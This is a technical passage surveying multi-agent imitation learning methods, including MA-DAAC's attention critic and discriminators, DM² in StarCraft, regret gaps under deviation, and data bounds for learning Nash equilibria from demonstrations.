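Jeon and colleagues built MA-DAAC (multi-agent discriminator-actor-attention-critic) by combining MA-AIRL's discriminator structure with the reinforcement learning algorithm MAAC. MAAC replaces the separate centralized critics of MAGAIL and MA-AIRL with a critic that the agents largely share.

### One round of training

The program keeps two stores of joint records, one for the demonstrations and one for the learners' own experience. Each record holds every agent's observation, action and next observation at one timestep. After the learners have acted for a while, training repeats these steps:

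1. Draw 1,000 joint records from the learners' buffer and 1,000 from the demonstrations.
2. Compute agent $i$'s reward for each of the learners' records, $r_i=\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$, from its current discriminator.
3. Update the critic with those records and rewards.
4. Update each actor with the critic's values.
5. Update the discriminators to tell the two batches apart.

The demonstrations affect only step 5. With local discriminators, $D_i$ receives agent $i$'s part of each record and nothing else.

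MAGAIL's algorithm, MACK, learns only from fresh experience, while MA-DAAC reuses old experience many times. Its buffer holds 1.25 million timesteps, or 50,000 episodes of 25 steps. Step 2 recomputes the rewards each time, so they stay current. But the discriminator's loss should be computed on records from the learners' current policies, and many of the records come from older ones. Suppose a learner in the coin game used to go left 90% of the time and now goes left half the time, as its expert does. If 70% of the moves in its buffer are left, the best discriminator still gives left a reward of −0.34 and right a reward of 0.51, which pushes the learner to go right more often than its expert. Jeon and colleagues made no correction for this and saw no harm from it in their experiments.

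### The attention critic

The critic comes from *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2018). Iqbal and Sha reasoned that an agent seldom needs to consider every other agent. A football defender, for example, watches nearby attackers and the player with the ball, but rarely the opposing goalkeeper. MADDPG's critics receive all agents' information in one long list, whereas this critic learns how much weight to give each agent at each timestep.

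To evaluate agent $i$, the critic first turns agent $i$'s observation into a vector $e_i$, and every other agent's observation and action into a vector $e_j$. It then computes

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((W_K e_j)^\top W_Q e_i\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big((W_K e_k)^\top W_Q e_i\big)},\qquad x_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,\sigma(W_V e_j)$$

The matrix $W_Q$ turns $e_i$ into a query, and $W_K$ turns each $e_j$ into a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger that agent's weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and the weights add up to 1. The matrix $W_V$ and a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ transform each other agent's $e_j$, and the vector $x_i$ is the weighted sum of the results. A small network takes $e_i$ and $x_i$ and outputs one value for each action that agent $i$ could take.

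Suppose one agent's key matches the query with a score of 4 and everyone else's with a score of 0. In a team of eight, that agent gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4+6)$, or about 90%. In a team of sixteen, it still gets about 80%, compared with 7% if the critic weighted everyone equally. The length of $x_i$ doesn't depend on the number of agents. All agents share the three matrices, and the critic uses four such sets, called heads, so it can focus on several agents for different reasons.

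Because the network outputs a value for every action, the program can subtract COMA's counterfactual baseline without extra passes through it. When the program updates an actor, it also draws all the agents' actions from their current policies, which avoids MADDPG's problem of using outdated actions from the replay buffer.

### Rover Tower and the measure of success

Iqbal and Sha also designed Rover Tower, the task that MA-DAAC's claim to scale depends on. Half of the agents are rovers, which can move but cannot see their surroundings. The other half are towers, which cannot move but can locate the rovers and their destinations. The environment pairs rovers with towers at random at the start of each episode. A tower can send its rover one of five messages at each step, and the pair loses reward in proportion to the rover's distance from its destination. Expert teams still score about 125,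 so the software evidently also gives some positive reward, probably a bonus for arriving.

Jeon and colleagues used this task with 8, 12 and 16 agents, along with three small ones. The speaker-and-listener task and the navigation task with three agents and three landmarks were cooperative. In the third, keep-away, one agent tries to reach a goal while another pushes it away. They trained the experts with MAAC on the true rewards and gave the learners 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. Unlike Song and colleagues, they did not start the learners from cloned policies.

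Scores differ in scale between tasks and between agents, so they defined a normalized score similarity:

$$\text{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{score}_i-\text{random}_i}{\text{expert}_i-\text{random}_i}$$

An agent that does no better than random play contributes 0, and one that equals its expert contributes 1.

Despite its name, the measure compares scores, not behaviour, which matters in competitive tasks. *Scalable and Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, a companion paper by Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), includes a fourth small task that is not in the main paper. In this task, predator-prey, three predators chase one prey. With 200 demonstrations, local discriminators and the attention critic, the trained predators scored 27.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for the expert predators. The trained prey scored −30.4, compared with −9.9 for the expert prey. The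 formula gives about 4, where perfect imitation would give 1, although the predators beat the prey far more heavily than the experts did. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the expert prey was hard to imitate because it could escape in any of several directions.

### Small tasks: a tie between discriminators

In the three small tasks, joint and local discriminators gave nearly the same results. With 50 demonstrations of the navigation task, MA-DAAC scored −80.2 with local discriminators and −80.8 with joint ones, close to the experts' −77.1. Random agents scored −178.6. In the speaker-and-listener task, the scores were −20.8 and −20.7.

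MA-DAAC's advantage on these tasks was speed. Most of that seems to come from reusing old experience, because the companion paper also tested a version that kept the replay buffer but gave each agent its own ordinary centralized critic. After 5,000 episodes of the speaker-and-listener task, with 200 demonstrations and local discriminators, this version and the attention critic both scored −18.7, while MACK was still at −29.9. (The companion paper calls the attention critic MAA2C and uses the name MAAC for the version without attention.)

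MA-DAAC learned quickly but did not always finish with the best score. In the main paper's 50,000-episode speaker-and-listener runs, it finished behind MAGAIL when demonstrations were scarce. With 50 demonstrations, MA-DAAC scored −20.8 and MAGAIL scored −17.7, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The paper's statement that MA-DAAC converges to the best performance of all the methods is therefore too broad.

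### Rover Tower: a wide gap

With larger teams, the choice of discriminator determined whether the agents learned the task at all. The table gives average scores after 100,000 episodes. Random agents scored between −8.4 and −7.0.

| Agents | Demonstrations | Expert | MAGAIL, local | MAGAIL, joint | MA-DAAC, local | MA-DAAC, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 127.5 | 76.9 | 22.7 | 123.6 | 27.8 |
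| 8 | 200 | 127.5 | 129.9 | 81.6 | 129.9 | 99.0 |
| 12 | 50 | 126.3 | 61.6 | 2.1 | 106.2 | 13.1 |
| 12 | 200 | 126.3 | 122.5 | 41.8 | 123.9 | 31.3 |
| 16 | 50 | 123.9 | 41.0 | −42.2 | 82.2 | −5.9 |
| 16 | 200 | 123.9 | 104.9 | 9.4 | 113.1 | 5.9 |

With 200 demonstrations and local discriminators, MA-DAAC's normalized similarity is about 1.02, 0.98 and 0.92 for the three team sizes. With joint discriminators, it falls from 0.79 to 0.29 and then to 0.10. MAGAIL shows the same pattern, so the failure of joint discriminators does not depend on the attention critic.

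In the main paper, the two kinds of discriminator differed in whose information they received and in whether their rewards depended on actions. The rewards from joint discriminators ignored actions because this had worked slightly better. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because the joint discriminators in the companion paper did receive actions and still led to a score of only 0.7 with 16 agents and 200 demonstrations, compared with 109.3 for local ones.

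The paper's summary tables show MA-DAAC's score minus MAGAIL's, in points, with both methods using local discriminators. With eight agents and 50 demonstrations, for instance, the gain is 46.7 (123.6 minus 76.9). "Retrained" refers to a second experiment, in which new agents learned from scratch with the rewards that the first agents had recovered.

| Agents | Imitation: 50 | 100 | 200 | Retrained: 50 | 100 | 200 |
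|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46.7 | 12.7 | 0.04 | 54.6 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| 12 | 44.6 | 20.2 | 1.4 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 44.9 |
| 16 | 41.2 | 25.0 | 8.1 | 56.3 | 43.4 | 48.9 |

MA-DAAC's lead in imitation is large with few demonstrations but nearly disappears with 200, at least after this much training. Even for the 8.1-point lead with 16 agents, the two confidence intervals overlap.

Comparing with MAGAIL exaggerates MA-DAAC's gains after retraining, because MAGAIL's discriminator is not meant to supply a lasting reward. MA-AIRL is a better baseline. With 200 demonstrations, new agents trained on MA-DAAC's rewards outscored those trained on MA-AIRL's by 16, 20 and 22 points for the three team sizes.

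Retraining also revealed a difference between local and joint discriminators on one of the small tasks, where the two had nearly tied. In navigation with 200 demonstrations, MA-DAAC's original learners scored −77.5 with local discriminators and −79.3 with joint ones. New agents trained on the recovered rewards scored −69.5 and −152.1, respectively. The local rewards produced agents better than the experts, while the joint rewards were close to useless. Evidently, a joint discriminator can guide one set of learners to good behaviour without producing a reward that can train another set.

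Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce the high correlations between recovered and true rewards that Yu, Song and Ermon had reported for MA-AIRL. They also found that agents could reach expert-level scores with a reward that correlated only weakly with the true one.

### Why the joint discriminator fails when the centralized critic does not

A joint discriminator and a centralized critic both receive information from the whole team, but only the discriminator failed with 16 agents, probably because it has less data. With 200 demonstrations, the discriminator has a fixed set of 5,000 expert timesteps, while the critic learns from a buffer of up to 1.25 million timesteps. Jeon and colleagues attribute the failure to the higher variance of training with wide inputs and, in the companion paper, to overfitting to the demonstrations.

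Rover Tower's random pairings make overfitting especially easy. If every one-to-one pairing is equally likely, eight agents can form $4!=24$ pairings, twelve can form 720 and sixteen can form 40,320. Two hundred demonstrations cover almost all of the 24 pairings, but at most 28% of the 720 and 0.5% of the 40,320. Joint observations reveal the pairing, since each rover receives its own tower's message. With 16 agents, a joint discriminator could therefore learn to reject the learners because their pairing is missing from the demonstrations, however well they play. A rover's own record probably looks much the same whichever tower is its partner, because any tower may have to direct any rover. Jeon and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the fall in scores with joint discriminators as the team grows.

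It also suggests that Rover Tower is a favorable test for local discriminators. Each pair's reward depends only on its own rover and destination, so a team of 16 amounts to eight two-agent problems with changing partners. A task in which all 16 agents had to coordinate at once would be a harder test, and the results give little evidence of how local discriminators would perform on it.

### Linear, quadratic and exponential growth

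Jeon and colleagues wrongly describe the growth of critics as exponential, both in their inputs and in their parameters, although a related quantity does grow exponentially.

Suppose each agent contributes 20 numbers, covering its observation and its action. One centralized critic then has $20N$ inputs, which is linear growth. Suppose also that every agent has a critic of its own with two hidden layers of 128 units. The first layer of each critic needs $128\times 20N$ weights and the second $128\times 128$, so $N$ critics together need

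$$N\,(128\times 20N+128^2)=2{,}560N^2+16{,}384N$$

weights, leaving out the small output layers. This is quadratic, because adding an agent adds one more critic and also widens all the existing ones. What grows exponentially is the number of joint actions, $5^N$ if every agent has five.

| Agents | Inputs per critic | Weights in all critics | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 160 | 295,000 | 390,625 |
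| 12 | 240 | 565,000 | 244 million |
| 16 | 320 | 918,000 | 153 billion |

Doubling the team from 8 to 16 agents doubles the number of inputs, roughly triples the number of weights and multiplies the number of joint actions by 390,625. If each agent's observation also gets longer as the team grows, the inputs and weights increase faster, but still not exponentially.

The published charts fit this arithmetic. In the companion paper, the axis for critic parameters runs from 300,000 to 900,000 for teams of 8 to 16. In the main paper, the axis for all trainable parameters goes up to about 1.5 million, assuming that a label printed as "15e6" should read 1.5e6. If the parameters grew in proportion to the number of joint actions, they would not fit on either chart. Three team sizes are too few to rule out a gentle exponential curve, but the structure of the networks rules it out. Iqbal and Sha also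 describe the increase as quadratic for MADDPG and linear for their own method.

The attention critic's parameter count grows linearly because each new agent adds one encoder and one output network, while the three matrices keep their size. It has more fixed parameters than separate critics, so its total is smaller only with 12 or 16 agents. This reduction brought a modest benefit. In the companion paper, with 16 agents and local discriminators, the attention critic scored 7 to 12 points higher than separate critics that also used replay. With eight agents, it scored 2 to 3 points higher.

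Joint discriminators failed because, as agents are added, the number of possible input combinations soon exceeds what any realistic set of demonstrations can cover. Their parameter counts do not explain the failure, since these also grow only linearly.

### Testing the two-part explanation

Jeon and colleagues credit the coordination to the centralized critics and the joint expert samples. In the companion paper, they call the joint expert samples "critical".

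The experiments cannot confirm this, because every method compared used both devices. Two small changes to the program would have tested it. In step 1, each expert's part of the record could have come from a different, randomly chosen timestep. In step 3, each agent could have learned a local critic from the same buffer. Running the program with neither change, with each change alone, and with both would have shown how much each device contributes.

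Shuffling the experts' timesteps leaves the expected loss of local discriminators unchanged, as in the coin game, so MA-DAAC with local discriminators should learn about as well from shuffled expert records as from aligned ones. *DM$^2$* (2022) later reported a similar test, without a centralized critic, that varied whether the experts' demonstrations were recorded in the same episodes.

The case for the centralized critic is stronger. The companion paper supports it by citing the poor results that Song and colleagues got when they ran GAIL on each agent separately. But those agents had also trained alongside clones instead of their eventual partners, which could by itself explain why they did poorly.

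Iqbal and Sha's own experiments are more informative. With the true rewards of Rover Tower and eight agents, DDPG, which has local critics, failed completely, while MADDPG, which is similar but has centralized critics, did well. An attention critic that had to weight all the other agents equally did poorly, and one that could learn its weights put most of a rover's attention on that rover's own tower. As the team grew, MADDPG's results worsened but the attention critic's did not. In a second task, where hunters collect treasure and deliver it to banks, the attention critic's lead over a version of MADDPG with a matching learning algorithm rose from 17% with four agents to 208% with twelve. DDPG did surprisingly well in that task with eight agents, probably because each agent could observe enough to predict its own rewards.

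This last result suggests why the Rover Tower finding may not carry over to imitation. The true reward depends on a rover's distance from a destination it cannot see, so a local critic has very little information for predicting it. The reward from a local discriminator depends on the message the rover received, the move it made and what it observed next, and a local critic receives most of that information directly. It still has to predict future messages, but it no longer has the harder task of estimating the distance to a hidden destination. A centralized critic may well speed up MA-DAAC's training, but probably by less than the results with true rewards suggest.

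A simpler explanation fits the results with local discriminators. The message in Rover Tower plays the same role as the visible coin in the coin game. A tower's record shows which message the expert sent for each position and destination, and a rover's record shows how the expert moved after each message. If each learner copies its own expert, the rover reaches its destination, because the two experts came from one team and used the same code. Neither learner needs to know what the other's expert was doing at the same moment.

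### When a discriminator cannot judge the message

One failure in the paper supports this account. Even with both devices, the agents could not learn to coordinate, because one agent's record lacked the necessary information.

Researchers sometimes leave actions out of a discriminator's input because, in single-agent inverse reinforcement learning, a reward that depends only on observations can remain useful when the environment changes. Jeon and colleagues found that local discriminators without actions in their input may fail in the speaker-and-listener task, where the speaker observes only the target's colour. The listener observes its own velocity, the landmarks' positions and the speaker's message, according to *Simple Speaker Listener*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for a current version of the task.

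Without actions, the speaker's discriminator receives the same colour twice, as the current and the next observation, whatever message the speaker sends.

Suppose the learning speaker picks one of three messages at random at the start of each episode and repeats it, while the listener has learned to go wherever the message directs it. The listener's record then looks exactly like its expert's, and neither discriminator can tell learner from expert, yet the listener reaches the right landmark only a third of the time. In MA-DAAC the situation is slightly worse, because the reward also contains the term $-\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$, which is larger for less likely actions. Since no other part of the reward opposes it, this term pushes the speaker towards random messages.

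If the speaker changes its message at every step, the listener's observations become noisy, and the listener's discriminator may detect this. But the resulting penalty goes to the listener, which does not control the message. The centralized critic cannot pass the penalty to the speaker, because the speaker's critic learns to predict the speaker's own rewards, which do not depend on whether the message was correct. The expert samples pair each colour with the right message, but this does not help because no discriminator receives both the colour and the message.

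Including the speaker's action in the discriminator's input solves the problem. The expert produces each of the three correct pairs of colour and message a third of the time, and a random speaker produces each a ninth of the time. The best discriminator therefore outputs 3/4 for a correct pair, which gives a reward of about 1.10, and outputs 0 for a wrong pair. The speaker can learn the code from its own record of colours and messages, whatever the listener is doing.

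A joint discriminator doesn't need actions, because the speaker's observation contains the colour and the listener's next observation contains the message. The experts' timesteps must then be aligned, since pairing a colour from one episode with a message from another would make wrong messages look normal. But joint discriminators were the ones that failed with 16 agents. Jeon and colleagues therefore left open how to learn rewards that work in large teams and still work when the environment changes.

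## DM²: imitating an expert team without a centralized critic

Every method in MA-DAAC's experiments had both a centralized critic and joint expert samples. DM², by Wang and colleagues, has no centralized critic, and its experiments compare giving agents demonstrations from the same episodes with giving them demonstrations from different ones. Unlike MA-DAAC's agents, which learn only from demonstrations, DM²'s agents also receive the task reward and use the demonstrations to learn faster.

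### How DM² combines two rewards

Each agent has its own policy, local critic and discriminator, and it learns with independent PPO. The agents share no network weights, unlike the independent PPO agents that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play together, and each stores its own observations and actions along with the team's reward.
2. Each agent's discriminator trains to tell that agent's observations from its expert's.
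3. The program adds the discriminator's output, scaled by a constant $c$, to the task reward.
4. Each agent updates its policy and critic on the combined reward.

Agent $i$'s reward is therefore

$$r_i = r_{\text{task}} + c\,D_i(o_i)$$

In the experiments, $c$ was 0.3 for two tasks and 0.05 for the third. If the discriminator outputs 0.8 for an observation and $c$ is 0.3, the agent receives an extra 0.24.

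These discriminators do not take actions as input, but in StarCraft an agent's observation includes nearby allies and enemies. A discriminator can therefore reward a marine for standing in a formation like its expert's, but not directly for the action that brought it there.

### Compatible demonstrations

The agents can all match their experts only if the experts' records are compatible. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of four tiles, each with room for one agent. Suppose expert 1's record shows agent 1 on tile A and agent 2 on another tile, while expert 2's record shows agent 2 on tile A and agent 1 elsewhere. Each record is possible on its own, but the agents cannot both match their own experts, because both would have to be on tile A.

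Demonstrations are compatible if some joint policy would produce every expert's marginal distribution at once. Demonstrations from experts that trained together in one environment are compatible, because the experts' joint policy produces all of them.

If every agent observes the full state, compatible records must contain each state equally often, because all the agents go through the same sequence of states. The two records in the grid are therefore incompatible, since one always has agent 1 on tile A and the other never does.

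Compatible demonstrations can still show bad teamwork, because compatibility guarantees only that the agents can reach their targets together. In the coin game, demonstrations from an expert that always goes left and one that always goes right are compatible, since the joint policy "left, right" produces both. Agents that copy these experts never match.

### From separate imitation to joint imitation

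The theory behind DM² explains how agents that each copy their own expert can end up copying the whole team. Let $p_i(s)$ be the probability that agent $i$ chooses the same action as its expert in state $s$. The chance that at least one of $K$ agents chooses differently is at most the sum of their individual chances of doing so. Therefore

$$P(\text{all match}) \;\ge\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i-(K-1)$$

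If three agents each match their expert 90% of the time, all three match at the same time at least 70% of the time, or 72.9% if their errors are independent. This lower bound weakens as the team grows. For ten such agents it is zero, although all ten would match about 35% of the time if their errors were independent.

The bound is useful because each $p_i$ depends on only one agent's policy, so an agent can raise the sum by copying its own expert more closely, without any information about its teammates.

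However, the team's overall success also depends on which states it reaches. Suppose robot A learns to walk more steadily, so the pair reaches the pillar more often, and the pillar is where robot B makes most of its mistakes. A has improved, yet B now matches its expert less often on average. To get around this, Wang and colleagues assume that the team visits every state with a probability of at least $\epsilon$ throughout training. They then replace the actual visiting frequencies with this minimum:

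$$L_\epsilon(\pi)=\epsilon\sum_{s}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i(s)$$

This quantity no longer depends on which states the team visits, so an update by A changes only A's terms. The quantity is at most $\epsilon K$ times the number of states, and it reaches that value only if every agent matches its expert in every state.

The team's true objective is the chance that all agents match, averaged over the states they visit, plus the constant $K-1$. $L_\epsilon$ is a lower bound on this objective, usually a very loose one. The true objective is at least $K-1$, because a probability cannot be negative. With three agents, $L_\epsilon$ can exceed $K-1$ only if the least-visited state receives at least two thirds of the visits it would get if the team visited all states equally. In most games, $L_\epsilon$ could therefore rise for a long time without showing that the team had improved.

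A quantity can keep rising towards a ceiling and still settle below it. The proof rules this out by assuming that imitation by a single agent converges to the expert's policy, and that each discriminator gives a fixed reward when the agent's action matches the expert's and nothing otherwise. With such a reward, copying the expert is best for an agent whatever its teammates do, which removes much of the difficulty of learning in a team. A real discriminator compares how often situations occur, which also depends on the teammates.

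The StarCraft experiments depart from the theory in several ways.

| Assumption in the theory | In the StarCraft experiments |
|---|---|
| Every agent observes the full state | Agents observe only what is within a fixed radius |
| The number of states is finite | Observations are continuous |
| Agents update in turn, each with a fully trained discriminator | All agents update after each batch of experience |
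| Discriminators reward matching actions | Discriminators do not receive actions |
| The team visits every state with some minimum probability | Impossible with continuous states |
| Experts are deterministic | Doubtful, because PPO trains stochastic policies |

The last assumption rules out the shared coin. A deterministic expert always acts the same way in the same state, so its choice cannot depend on a hidden signal. Wang and colleagues write in a footnote that the theory extends to stochastic experts if one averages over the experts' actions, but this does not seem to work, because the expert's own policy may no longer score best. If a single expert goes left 60% of the time, a learner that copies its policy exactly chooses the same side as the expert in 52% of trials, while one that always goes left does so in 60%.

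In the coin game, the extended theory gives no guidance, because each learner matches its expert half the time whatever it does, so the lower bound stays at $1/2+1/2-1=0$. But the actual chance that both learners match their experts is 1/4 if they toss separate coins, 1/2 if they both always go left, and 0 if they always choose different sides.

A further theorem shows that if the experts are in a Nash equilibrium for the task, they are also in equilibrium for any positive mixture of the task reward and the imitation reward, because no expert can gain on either part by changing only its own policy. The theorem does not show that learners will reach this equilibrium, and it does not cover experts that are still improving.

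### Results in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues tested DM² in three StarCraft battles: five marines against six, three stalkers against four zealots, and three stalkers against three zealots. They trained each method with five random seeds and measured its win rate over 32 test battles at regular intervals. Each set of demonstrations contained 1,000 joint trajectories of observations without actions. In the main tests, the experts were independent PPO agents saved partway through training, when they won about 30% or 50% of their battles.

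DM² learned faster than independent PPO, which had no demonstrations, but more slowly than QMIX and RMAPPO, two methods with centralized training. QMIX combines the agents' local values into a team value with a mixing network, as MIFQ does, and RMAPPO is MAPPO using networks with memory. In the battle of five marines against six, DM², independent PPO and QMIX all ended at similar win rates, so the demonstrations sped up learning there but did not improve the final result.

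Unlike DM²'s agents, those of QMIX and RMAPPO shared policy weights, so their lead cannot be attributed to centralized information alone. QMIX's results were also sensitive to its network design, and adding one layer made it perform much worse in the marine battle.

The learners won more often than the teams they imitated and did about equally well with the 30% and 50% experts, so the experts did not need to be excellent. In another test, with experts from ten stages of training, better demonstrations led to better results, but the gains soon levelled off. Demonstrations from QMIX experts sometimes worked only after Wang and colleagues made those experts take occasional random actions, because the demonstrations otherwise restricted the learners' exploration too much.

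Agents that received only the discriminators' imitation reward won far fewer battles than agents that received only the task reward. Part of the reason may be that the imitation reward, as the published algorithm defines it, is never negative, so agents can collect more of it by making a battle last longer. Behavioural cloning before training didn't help. The cloned agents fell short of the experts, and any advantage they had disappeared as training with PPO went on.

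The better evidence that DM² benefits mainly from the coordination in the demonstrations comes from comparing demonstrations that show similar individual skill but different degrees of teamwork. Wang and colleagues also cite the failure of pure imitation, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because a reward for reaching the situations that competent players reach could speed up learning even for an agent with no teammates.

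### Trained together or recorded together

Wang and colleagues made that comparison in the battle of five marines against six. They varied whether the experts had trained as one team and whether their demonstrations came from the same episodes, which gives four kinds of data:

| | Same episodes | Different episodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Co-trained experts** | One expert team plays, and each learner receives its own expert's part of every episode. This is standard DM². | The same expert team plays, but each learner's demonstrations come from a separate set of episodes. |
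| **Experts from different teams** | Experts that trained in separate teams play together, and each learner receives its own expert's part. | Experts come from separate teams, and each learner's demonstrations come from a separate set of episodes. |

The researchers trained the expert teams with the same algorithm but different random seeds, so that experts from different teams would be about equally skilled. They ran the comparison with both weaker and stronger experts.

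Co-training the experts made the biggest difference. Demonstrations from co-trained experts helped the learners in a way that demonstrations from experts of different teams did not. Recording the experts in the same episodes had no noticeable effect. This pattern held at both levels of expert skill.

Each marine can learn the right formation from its own expert's demonstrations alone, because the expert's observations include the allies it fought beside in whichever episode they come from. The researchers had thought that concurrently sampled demonstrations might help because each marine observes its allies, so its discriminator scores the allies' positions too.

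The most informative case is experts who trained on different teams but were recorded playing together. Their demonstrations are compatible by definition, because one joint policy produced them all, yet they did not help the way demonstrations from co-trained experts did. The likely reason is that these experts had not learned to work with each other. For example, marines from different teams might have different habits about which enemy to attack first, and recordings of them together would show the resulting confusion.

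A mixed team may also have won fewer battles, even though its members came from equally good teams. The learners did about as well with experts that won 30% of their battles as with experts that won 50%, so a small drop in win rate probably would not explain the result, but a large one might.

These results count against Jeon and colleagues' view that joint expert samples are critical for coordination. They come from one battle and five training runs, and the task reward could have made up for information missing from the demonstrations. Still, they are consistent with the calculation that aligning the experts' timesteps does not change a local discriminator's expected loss.

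The evidence about the centralized critic is less clear. DM² shows that demonstrations can help a team without one, as long as the agents also receive the task reward. MA-DAAC's agents had centralized critics and imitated their experts well without any task reward. The critics may explain this difference, but it may also be because MA-DAAC's discriminators take actions as input, because it reuses old experience, or because the tasks were different.

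### Why perfect imitation may not survive a deviation

In all these experiments, every agent followed the policy it had learned. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, by Tang, Swamy and colleagues (2024), considers agents that may have reasons to do something else. Its example is a navigation app that learns to recommend routes by imitating an earlier version's recommendations. A driver in a hurry might ignore a long route and take another.

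Let $\sigma_E$ be the expert's way of recommending actions and $\sigma$ the learner's, and let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s expected return if everyone follows $\sigma$. The value gap is the most that any agent loses when the learner replaces the expert and everyone obeys:

$$\text{value gap}=\max_i\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

Regret is the most that any agent could gain by deviating while the others obey. If $\phi_i$ is a rule for departing from the recommendations, then

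$$R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big],\qquad \text{regret gap}=R(\sigma)-R(\sigma_E)$$

When agents have independent policies and no one recommends actions, researchers call the same kind of quantity exploitability or the Nash gap. It is zero exactly when the agents are in a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a trip takes 20 steps, and every driver who stays on the main road earns 0. A driver can reach a side road only by turning off at the first step. If a driver did so, the expert would redirect the others so that the side road also earned 0. The learner has no recordings of that situation and redirects them badly, so the driver who turned off earns 1 at each of the remaining 19 steps. As long as everyone obeys, the learner and the expert behave identically, so the value gap is 0. But the regret gap is 19, and it grows with the length of the trip.

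Tang and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the learner exactly reproduces the frequency of every state and joint action. A joint discriminator with perfectly aligned samples would not prevent it, because the missing information is about states that the experts never visited. A shared coin would not help either, because the learner in this setting already draws all the agents' recommendations together, which has the same effect.

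Deviations matter less in the StarCraft battles because one program controls all the units and they share one reward, so no unit can gain at its teammates' expense. The value gap is therefore a reasonable measure there. Unfamiliar states can still be a problem for a cooperative team, for example if a robot's motor fails or a person replaces one of the robots.

For standard methods, the bounds on the value gap are the same as for a single agent. With an average error of $\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps, they are proportional to $\varepsilon H^2$ for cloning and to $\varepsilon H$ for inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner practises in the environment.

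Bounds on the regret gap need stronger assumptions. Tang and colleagues assume that the expert visits every state with a probability of at least $\beta$, and that a single wrong step reduces later reward by at most $u$. The bound for both methods is then proportional to $\varepsilon uH/\beta$. If the expert spends a thousandth of its time in the rarest state, $1/\beta$ multiplies the bound by 1,000. Practice in the environment no longer gives a better bound, because the learner sees where a deviation leads but not how the expert would respond.

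Two algorithms from the same paper remove the factor $1/\beta$:

- **MALICE** gives more weight to errors in states that a deviation would make common. If a deviation leads to some state 10% of the time and the expert visits it 0.1% of the time, errors there count 100 times as much. The expert must still visit every state.
- **BLADES** extends DAgger to teams. It simulates the agents' deviations and asks the expert what to recommend in the states they lead to.

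Both are impractical as they stand because they go through every possible deviation. An agent with two actions and 20 states has about 1.1 trillion ways to respond to recommendations. Tang and colleagues left practical versions for later work.

### How much expert data an unexploitable policy needs

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) calculated how many demonstrations a learner needs to get close to a Nash equilibrium. Their main results concern two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so each player benefits from exploiting the other's mistakes.

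The answer depends on a concentrability coefficient, $C$, which measures how well the demonstrations cover the states that an exploiting opponent would seek out. It depends on the largest ratios between how often such an opponent would bring the game to a state and how often the experts visit it. If the opponent would reach a state 20% of the time and the experts visit it 1% of the time, the ratio for that state is 20. According to the proof, the amount of data behavioural cloning needs to bring the Nash gap below $\varepsilon$ grows as $C^2/\varepsilon^2$, so a coefficient 20 times as large raises the estimate 400-fold.

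If the experts never visit a state that an exploiting opponent would reach, the coefficient is infinite. Freihaut and colleagues construct a game of this kind in which every method that learns from a fixed dataset can fail, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

The later paper *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with three states to show that good coverage of replies to the expert is not enough. In the first state, player 2 chooses whether to move to the second, where nobody earns anything, or to the third, where the players play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1 if both play well. Player 2 has no reason to choose the third state against an expert, so the recordings never include it. A learner playing as player 1 then has no example of how to play there, and player 2 can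 profit by moving to that state.

The demonstrations therefore have to cover moves that would be mistakes against the expert but work against a flawed copy. The coefficient $C_{\max}$ accounts for these moves. The paper proves that any method with a fixed dataset needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case, and that cloning needs at most about $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. A better method could reduce the dependence on $C_{\max}$, but not on $\varepsilon$.

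A learner that can query the expert during training does not depend on this coefficient. The table compares how the amount of expert data in each proof grows as the learner must get closer to equilibrium.

| Method | Access to the expert | Growth with $\varepsilon$ | Effect of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Fixed dataset | $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times the data |
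| MAIL-BRO | Queries, plus a program that computes best responses | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Queries | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Queries | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

MAIL-BRO has each learner play against an opponent that best-responds to it, then queries the expert for the actions to take in the states that result. MURMAIL replaces that opponent with one that looks for states where the learner and the expert differ most. Finding this opponent takes many more queries. MAIL-WARM begins with a warm-up phase in which it learns, without task rewards, how to reach each state of the game.

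MAIL-WARM's better growth with $\varepsilon$ does not always mean it needs less data, because its bound also grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, compared with the fourth power for cloning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, cloning has the smaller published bound in a game with ten steps, ten states and two actions per player until $C_{\max}$ reaches about 630. In the experiments with MURMAIL, cloning could also be more efficient when the coefficient was finite, but it failed when the coefficient was infinite.

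All of these results treat each state as unrelated to the others. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets a learner apply what it learns in one state to others with similar features. A new position in a board game may then be covered if the experts played similar ones. The coverage coefficient depends on the features instead of the individual states and can be much smaller. The features must still capture the relevant differences between states. If all states had the same features, the coefficient would take its lowest possible value, but the learner could not tell one position from another. A neural-network version that queries the expert clearly outperformed cloning in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

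### Games in which small errors are safe

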